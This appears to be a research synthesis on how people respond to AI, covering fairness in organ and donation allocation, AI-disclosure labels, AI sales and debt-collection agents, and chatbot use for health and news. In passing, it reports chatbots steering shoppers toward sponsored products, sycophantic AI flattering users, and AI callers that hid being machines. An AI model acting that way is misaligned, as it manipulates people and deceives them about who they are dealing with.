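*Factors Associated With Willingness to Become a Living Organ Donor*, an analysis of American survey data, found that people's willingness to donate was associated with how fair they thought the transplant system was, their knowledge, and their economic circumstances. People who trust hospitals in general may be both more likely to think the system is fair and more willing to donate, so the association does not establish that perceived fairness is the cause.

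An AI could increase giving if people think it is fairer than a human. *When AI Chatbots Ask for Donations* cites research in which people saw AI as more objective and equitable, and were therefore more willing to help. The effect would presumably depend on which rule the AI followed. At Kiva, a platform where members of the public fund small loans, one person interviewed for *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) thought that treating every loan the same might be unfair to borrowers, because loans differ.

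The table lists how close each study came to testing whether perceived fairness changes giving when AI is involved.

| Study | What it did about fairness | What people gave | AI involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Should AI allocate livers for transplant* | Measured whether AI seemed more or less biased than humans | Stated willingness to donate organs | Yes |
| Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues | Varied the reason for which a patient lost priority | Nothing | Indirectly |
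| Abel and colleagues | Measured how fair the evaluation seemed | Time | Yes |
| *Spreading the Wealth* | Measured how fair it seemed to divide a gift | Real money | No |
| *Factors Associated With Willingness to Become a Living Organ Donor* | Measured how fair the transplant system seemed | Stated willingness to donate organs | No |

None of these studies varied how fairly an AI distributes donations and then measured what people gave. The liver pilot included questions about both bias and donating, but the researchers used the answers on bias to predict whether people found AI acceptable, not whether they would donate. Perceived bias did predict acceptance (coefficient 0.16), as did worries that AI would dehumanise healthcare (0.29) and miss the nuances of a case (0.17), which suggests that fairness is one concern among several. It is therefore plausible but unproven that people give more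 when an AI distributes donations fairly, and the size of any effect is unknown.

If about 10% of people say that AI allocation of organs would make them less likely to donate, for any reason, then concerns about fairness can deter roughly 10% at most. This limit holds only while nothing goes wrong, because the pilot's participants read about no mistakes. More than a third of the parents who had favoured Johnson and Zhang's tutoring algorithm turned against it once they learned it was biased. A transplant service in a similar scandal could lose far more donors than the pilot suggests.

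Settling the question would take more people than most of these experiments had. Gifts in Talhelm's first experiment had a standard deviation of about 23 tokens. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an unfair rule lowers gifts by 5 tokens, a researcher would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23² / 5² ≈ 330

people in each of two groups. Finding out whether donors punish an AI more than a human for the same unfair rule would take four groups. If the extra punishment were also 5 tokens, each group would need about 660 people.

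## What consumers do when AI is offered or disclosed

People's use of AI has grown quickly even as their opinion of it has worsened. In six countries, the share of people using ChatGPT or a similar tool every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 (Reuters Institute, *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 2025) and 51% by 2026 (Simon, *AI is becoming an information gateway*, 2026). So what people tell pollsters is a poor guide to what they will do. Their behaviour also depends on whether they choose to use an AI or learn that one was involved in something they were about to buy.

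### Labels on products

*Machines vs. Humans* (2019), a field experiment by Luo and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that disclosing the use of AI drives buyers away. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers were told at the start of the call that they were talking to a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

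Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site where backers pay for projects that don't exist yet, has required creators since August 2023 to say how they use AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared projects that used AI with projects that did not, before and after the rule. Funds raised by AI projects fell by 39.8% relative to the others, and the number of backers fell by 23.9%. The remaining backers must have given less each, by roughly

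1 − (1 − 0.398) / (1 − 0.239) ≈ 21%

This comparison assumes that the two groups of projects would have followed the same trend without the rule. That is doubtful, because American concern about AI rose by 14 points in the months before it, and some backers may have lost interest in AI projects anyway. The wording of the disclosures is better evidence that disclosure itself mattered. Projects lost more when AI did more of the work, and less when creators described its role in detail and sounded sincere. A very upbeat tone increased the loss. Wang and Liang found the same pattern in four online experiments in which they rewrote real disclosures, so differences between the projects can't explain all of it.

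Hiding the AI is risky too. *AI-washing* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 400 people learned what a company said about its use of AI and what it really did. Attitudes averaged 3.39 towards a company that truthfully denied using AI and 2.12 towards one that falsely denied it, a gap of almost one standard deviation. But a company that admitted using AI did no better than one that falsely boasted of using it. Purchase intention averaged 2.04 for the first and 2.22 for the second, a difference that could be chance. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, cited in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), people also trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

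Consumers in a market for computer games did not penalize AI designs, even when they knew who had designed them. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had amateurs and creative professionals design simple games with help from an AI coding agent, and had an AI design others alone. Consumers tried a game, then said how much of their own money they would pay to play it for at least another minute. In the first study they offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the human ones. Across the studies, the AI's games sold for 6.8 cents more than the human ones when consumers did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did.

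That is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds. The reported p-value of 0.79 implies a standard error of about 3 cents on the 0.8-cent difference, so disclosure could have lowered the price of the AI's games by nearly 7 cents, or about 15%, though not by anything like the 40% lost on Kickstarter. Without the label, consumers couldn't tell which games the AI had designed. They put the chance that a human had designed a game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the others. With the label, they correctly remembered who had designed 93% of the games.

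| Study | What people knew before paying | Effect of disclosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Machines vs. Humans* | What a caller told them | Purchases down by about 80% |
| Wang and Liang | A description of an unfinished project | Funds down by about 40% |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | How the game played | None detectable |

The most plausible reason for the difference is that a label matters when people have to guess at quality, and someone who has played a game doesn't have to guess. The game designers' own predictions give some support for this. Before seeing the AI's work, amateurs expected their own games to fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea. But the three studies also differ in date and in the sums involved, and Conlon and Schwardmann's "human" games were made with an AI's help. Even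 when buyers can judge quality, they might still pay extra for some things, such as furniture, because a person made them.

Labels on advice and information do even less to change behaviour. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy messages were about equally persuasive whether researchers attributed them to an expert AI, a policy expert or nobody. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which a plain notice that they were dealing with AI changed none of their opinions of it. A stronger warning, that the AI tended to flatter them and this could affect them, slightly lowered their rating of its answers (d = −0.14) but hardly changed how far they followed its advice.

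Shoppers also seem to learn little from labels. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of 2,012 people, chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products, sometimes with a label saying so. After the researchers explained the manipulation in full, sales fell by 5 points among shoppers who had seen the label, and by nearly the same amount among those who had not. If the label had already put shoppers on their guard, the explanation should have had less effect on them.

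### Shop assistants and debt collectors

Online shops now let customers choose between chatting with a disclosed AI and not chatting at all. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, randomly varied what 14.8 million visitors saw on 100 websites between May and September 2026. On 20 sites with human chat staff, 11.26% of those who chatted with Javo, an agent that opened by saying it was an AI, bought or booked something, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Satisfaction averaged 4.42 out of 5 for Javo and 4.43 for the staff, though only about a tenth of customers seem to have answered that question. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

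Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, and nobody independent reviewed the statistics. One result looks odd. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, and by 16.9% compared with a rival AI agent in the same chat window. Together these imply that the rival changed revenue by

1.100 / 1.169 − 1 ≈ −6%

compared with having no agent, although about 92% of visitors never wrote to it. The comparison with human staff also covers only people who started a chat, so shoppers who dislike AI could simply have left the window closed. That is a big difference from the 2019 sales calls, where the machine rang the customer. A disclosed AI probably loses few sales among people who have chosen to talk to it, which doesn't show that it would lose few among everyone.

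Customers who accept an AI assistant may not want it to act like a friend. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), 386 people read a conversation with an AI service agent. Satisfaction averaged 4.91 when the agent made small talk and 5.79 when it did not, a medium-to-large effect (d = −0.62).

Debt collection is a harder test for AI, because customers would rather not pay. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Chinese online lender that each month took a random tenth of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). An AI made the calls for half of these debts during the first five days of delinquency, and people made them for the other half. From the sixth day, people made all the calls. By day 5, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then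 barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

Borrowers called by the AI were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds than those called by humans, but the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi, Huang and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. The AI may also have been a poor negotiator, since its calls were 31 seconds shorter and the company's software dates from around 2021. But poor negotiation alone doesn't easily explain the lasting damage, because borrowers first called by inexperienced humans caught up within days.

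AI debt collectors do not always do worse than human ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised field experiments in which AI agents collected 49% to 94% more than human workers when the emotion they expressed suited the situation. The borrowers did not know they were talking to an AI, so the results do not show whether people would accept an AI collector if they were told.

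People's stated views of AI debt collectors are milder than the Chinese borrowers' behaviour. In *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026), 3,514 Europeans read the script of a phone call in which a debtor agreed a payment plan with a human or an AI. On five-point scales, trust in the information averaged 4.23 for both. The human seemed slightly fairer (4.33 against 4.24) but left people feeling more judged (2.40 against 2.09). Two of the researchers work for a company that collects debts, and the human script included a longer wait, which may have made the AI look better. People could also trust an AI as much as a human and still repay it less, so these ratings alone would not have revealed the behaviour that cost the Chinese lender money.

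### Health questions

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 34% of American adults used AI chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The table shows some of their reasons. The last column divides each share of all adults by 34%.

| Reason | All adults | Chatbot health users |
|---|---|---|
| To get health information quickly | 28% | 82% |
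| To diagnose symptoms | 25% | 74% |
| Because it is cheap or free | 22% | 65% |
| To ask about things they are uncomfortable discussing | 18% | 53% |
| To help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% | 44% |

Use goes with attitude. Among adults more excited than concerned about AI, 60% use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those more concerned than excited. But the second group is much larger. It made up 52% of the same sample, and the excited made up 9%, so their shares of all chatbot health users are

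concerned: 0.52 × 21 / 34 ≈ 32%
excited: 0.09 × 60 / 34 ≈ 16%

Mainly worried people therefore outnumber mainly excited ones by two to one among Americans who take health questions to a chatbot.

Nearly all users found the health information they got from chatbots at least somewhat helpful, and 47% found it extremely or very helpful. People who got bad answers may have stopped using chatbots for health, which would inflate these figures. Users were more divided over privacy, with 29% extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable and 26% not comfortable.

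This behaviour may contradict people's stated opinions less than it seems to. In the same survey, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while a quarter of adults ask a chatbot to diagnose their symptoms. These could be entirely different people, since the two shares add up to only 85%. Someone could also reasonably be in both groups, because a person who asks a chatbot decides what to do with the answer, while a patient whose hospital uses AI may not.

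Young adults are more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support, yet 49% of adults under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% said they do more to help. Those who see more harm may be thinking of other people or describing their own experience.

### News

People accept AI much more readily as a way to find information than as a way to make news. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Argentina, in August and September. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI (Abu-Fadel, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, 2026), compared with 19% for news made by AI with human oversight and 67% for news made by humans (fg-zettelkasten, *Generative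 AI and News Report 2026*, 2026). The 7-point gain from oversight fits evidence from other fields that people want the human to do the work and the AI to help.

The share of people who used AI to get information in the past week rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. Over the same period, the share who used it for news rose from 3% to 9%.

A separate survey, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, well below the 37% who trust most news most of the time. But 44% of users trust it, compared with 17% of non-users. If users are the 10% who get news from chatbots each week, the overall figure is

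0.10 × 44 + 0.90 × 17 ≈ 20%

so it mostly records the opinion of people who have never relied on the product. Trust and use are also strongly related across countries, more strongly than for social media.

Simon's figures for users are even higher. Of those who had used AI for news, 72% trusted the answers, as did 75% of those who asked it factual questions and 76% of those who asked for advice. The 72% is probably higher than the 44% because Simon's respondents judged answers they had received, while the other survey asked about chatbot news in general. Neither survey shows whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust.

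### Price, speed and accuracy

Before ChatGPT, an American survey suggested that practical advantages easily overcame a mild preference for humans. For *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch gave about 4,000 people one of four situations: winning a coffee shop gift card, getting a bank loan, joining a clinical trial, or facing a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. They randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm to make the decision, described the price, speed and accuracy of both, and let the person switch. When error rates were unknown and everything else was equal, 65% chose the human. Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm.

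The next table takes its figures from Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, which summarises the survey.

| Comparison | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Algorithm offered a better price or benefit / the same | 61% / 43% |
| Algorithm was faster / equally fast | 57% / 48% |
| Decision was about a gift card / a traffic fine | 56% / 44% |
| Researchers first assigned an algorithm / a human | 62% / 42% |

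A random starting point shifted people's choices by 20 percentage points, about as much as a better price did, so many people evidently had no strong preference. Bambauer and Risch conclude that price mattered more than accuracy, but most people refused an error-prone algorithm even at a better price. Only 26% chose it over a human of unknown accuracy when the prices were the same, and 42% did when the algorithm had the better price. When one option was clearly more accurate, 74% chose it.

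The choices in the Bambauer and Risch survey were hypothetical, the survey left out grave decisions such as criminal sentencing, and opinion has soured since. Convenience still seems to matter more than trust when people choose to use an AI themselves. In Simon's survey, 64% of those asked why they use AI chose faster and easier answers, 56% liked being able to converse with it, and 21% said it was more reliable than other sources. Low cost matters to about two-thirds of chatbot health users. Buyers who find AI in a product seem less forgiving, since Kickstarter backers withdrew money. Price may not have affected their decision, because nothing suggests that they got a discount for the AI. Repeating the Bambauer and Risch survey with real money, and with the AI option cheaper by varying amounts, would show how large a discount people now need to accept AI.

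### Why people use AI they say they distrust

Low stakes explain only part of this use. Asking a chatbot to explain a news story risks little, and people in the older survey were about 12 percentage points more willing to let an algorithm decide about a gift card than about a fine. But 15% of American adults use a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor, where a wrong answer could be fatal.

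A lack of alternatives could explain AI use by students who wanted help at 2 AM and by borrowers who couldn't choose who called them. It could also explain exposure that people didn't ask for, such as when 57% of people in Simon's survey saw or used AI answers in a search engine in the previous week. It explains deliberate use less well. Upper-income adults and college graduates are among the most likely to ask chatbots health questions, and they generally have the best access to doctors. Cost and embarrassment do keep some people away from doctors, but if lack of access were the main cause, poorer people should use chatbots most.

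People can use an AI without trusting it if they check its answers, and some do. In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 countries, 9% of people said they use chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. At most, about 4 in 9 users check regularly, since people tend to overstate such habits and some click only because they want more detail. Chatbot users are more likely than search users to click to verify the news, so doubt does play a part. But a third of them ask the chatbot itself whether a source is reliable, which suggests they trust it to some extent.

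General worry about AI is the hardest explanation to isolate. Worried people use chatbots for health about a third as often as excited people, so their survey answers do reflect their behavior. But a fifth of worried people still use chatbots for health, which shows that people can worry about AI and still find it useful.

Much of the puzzle disappears if we separate users from non-users and count a little trust as trust. Most people who use AI for a purpose trust the answers they get for that purpose. Still, Quinnipiac found that 51% of American adults research topics with AI and 21% trust its information most of the time, so at least 30% use it for research without trusting it that much. For many of them, a free answer that arrives in seconds is probably good enough if it is right some of the time. The surveys cannot distinguish people with this modest trust from people who distrust AI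 but check its answers, because they rely on people's own accounts of how often they check. Researchers could do so by asking people how much they trust a chatbot and then recording, with their permission, which of its answers they look up.
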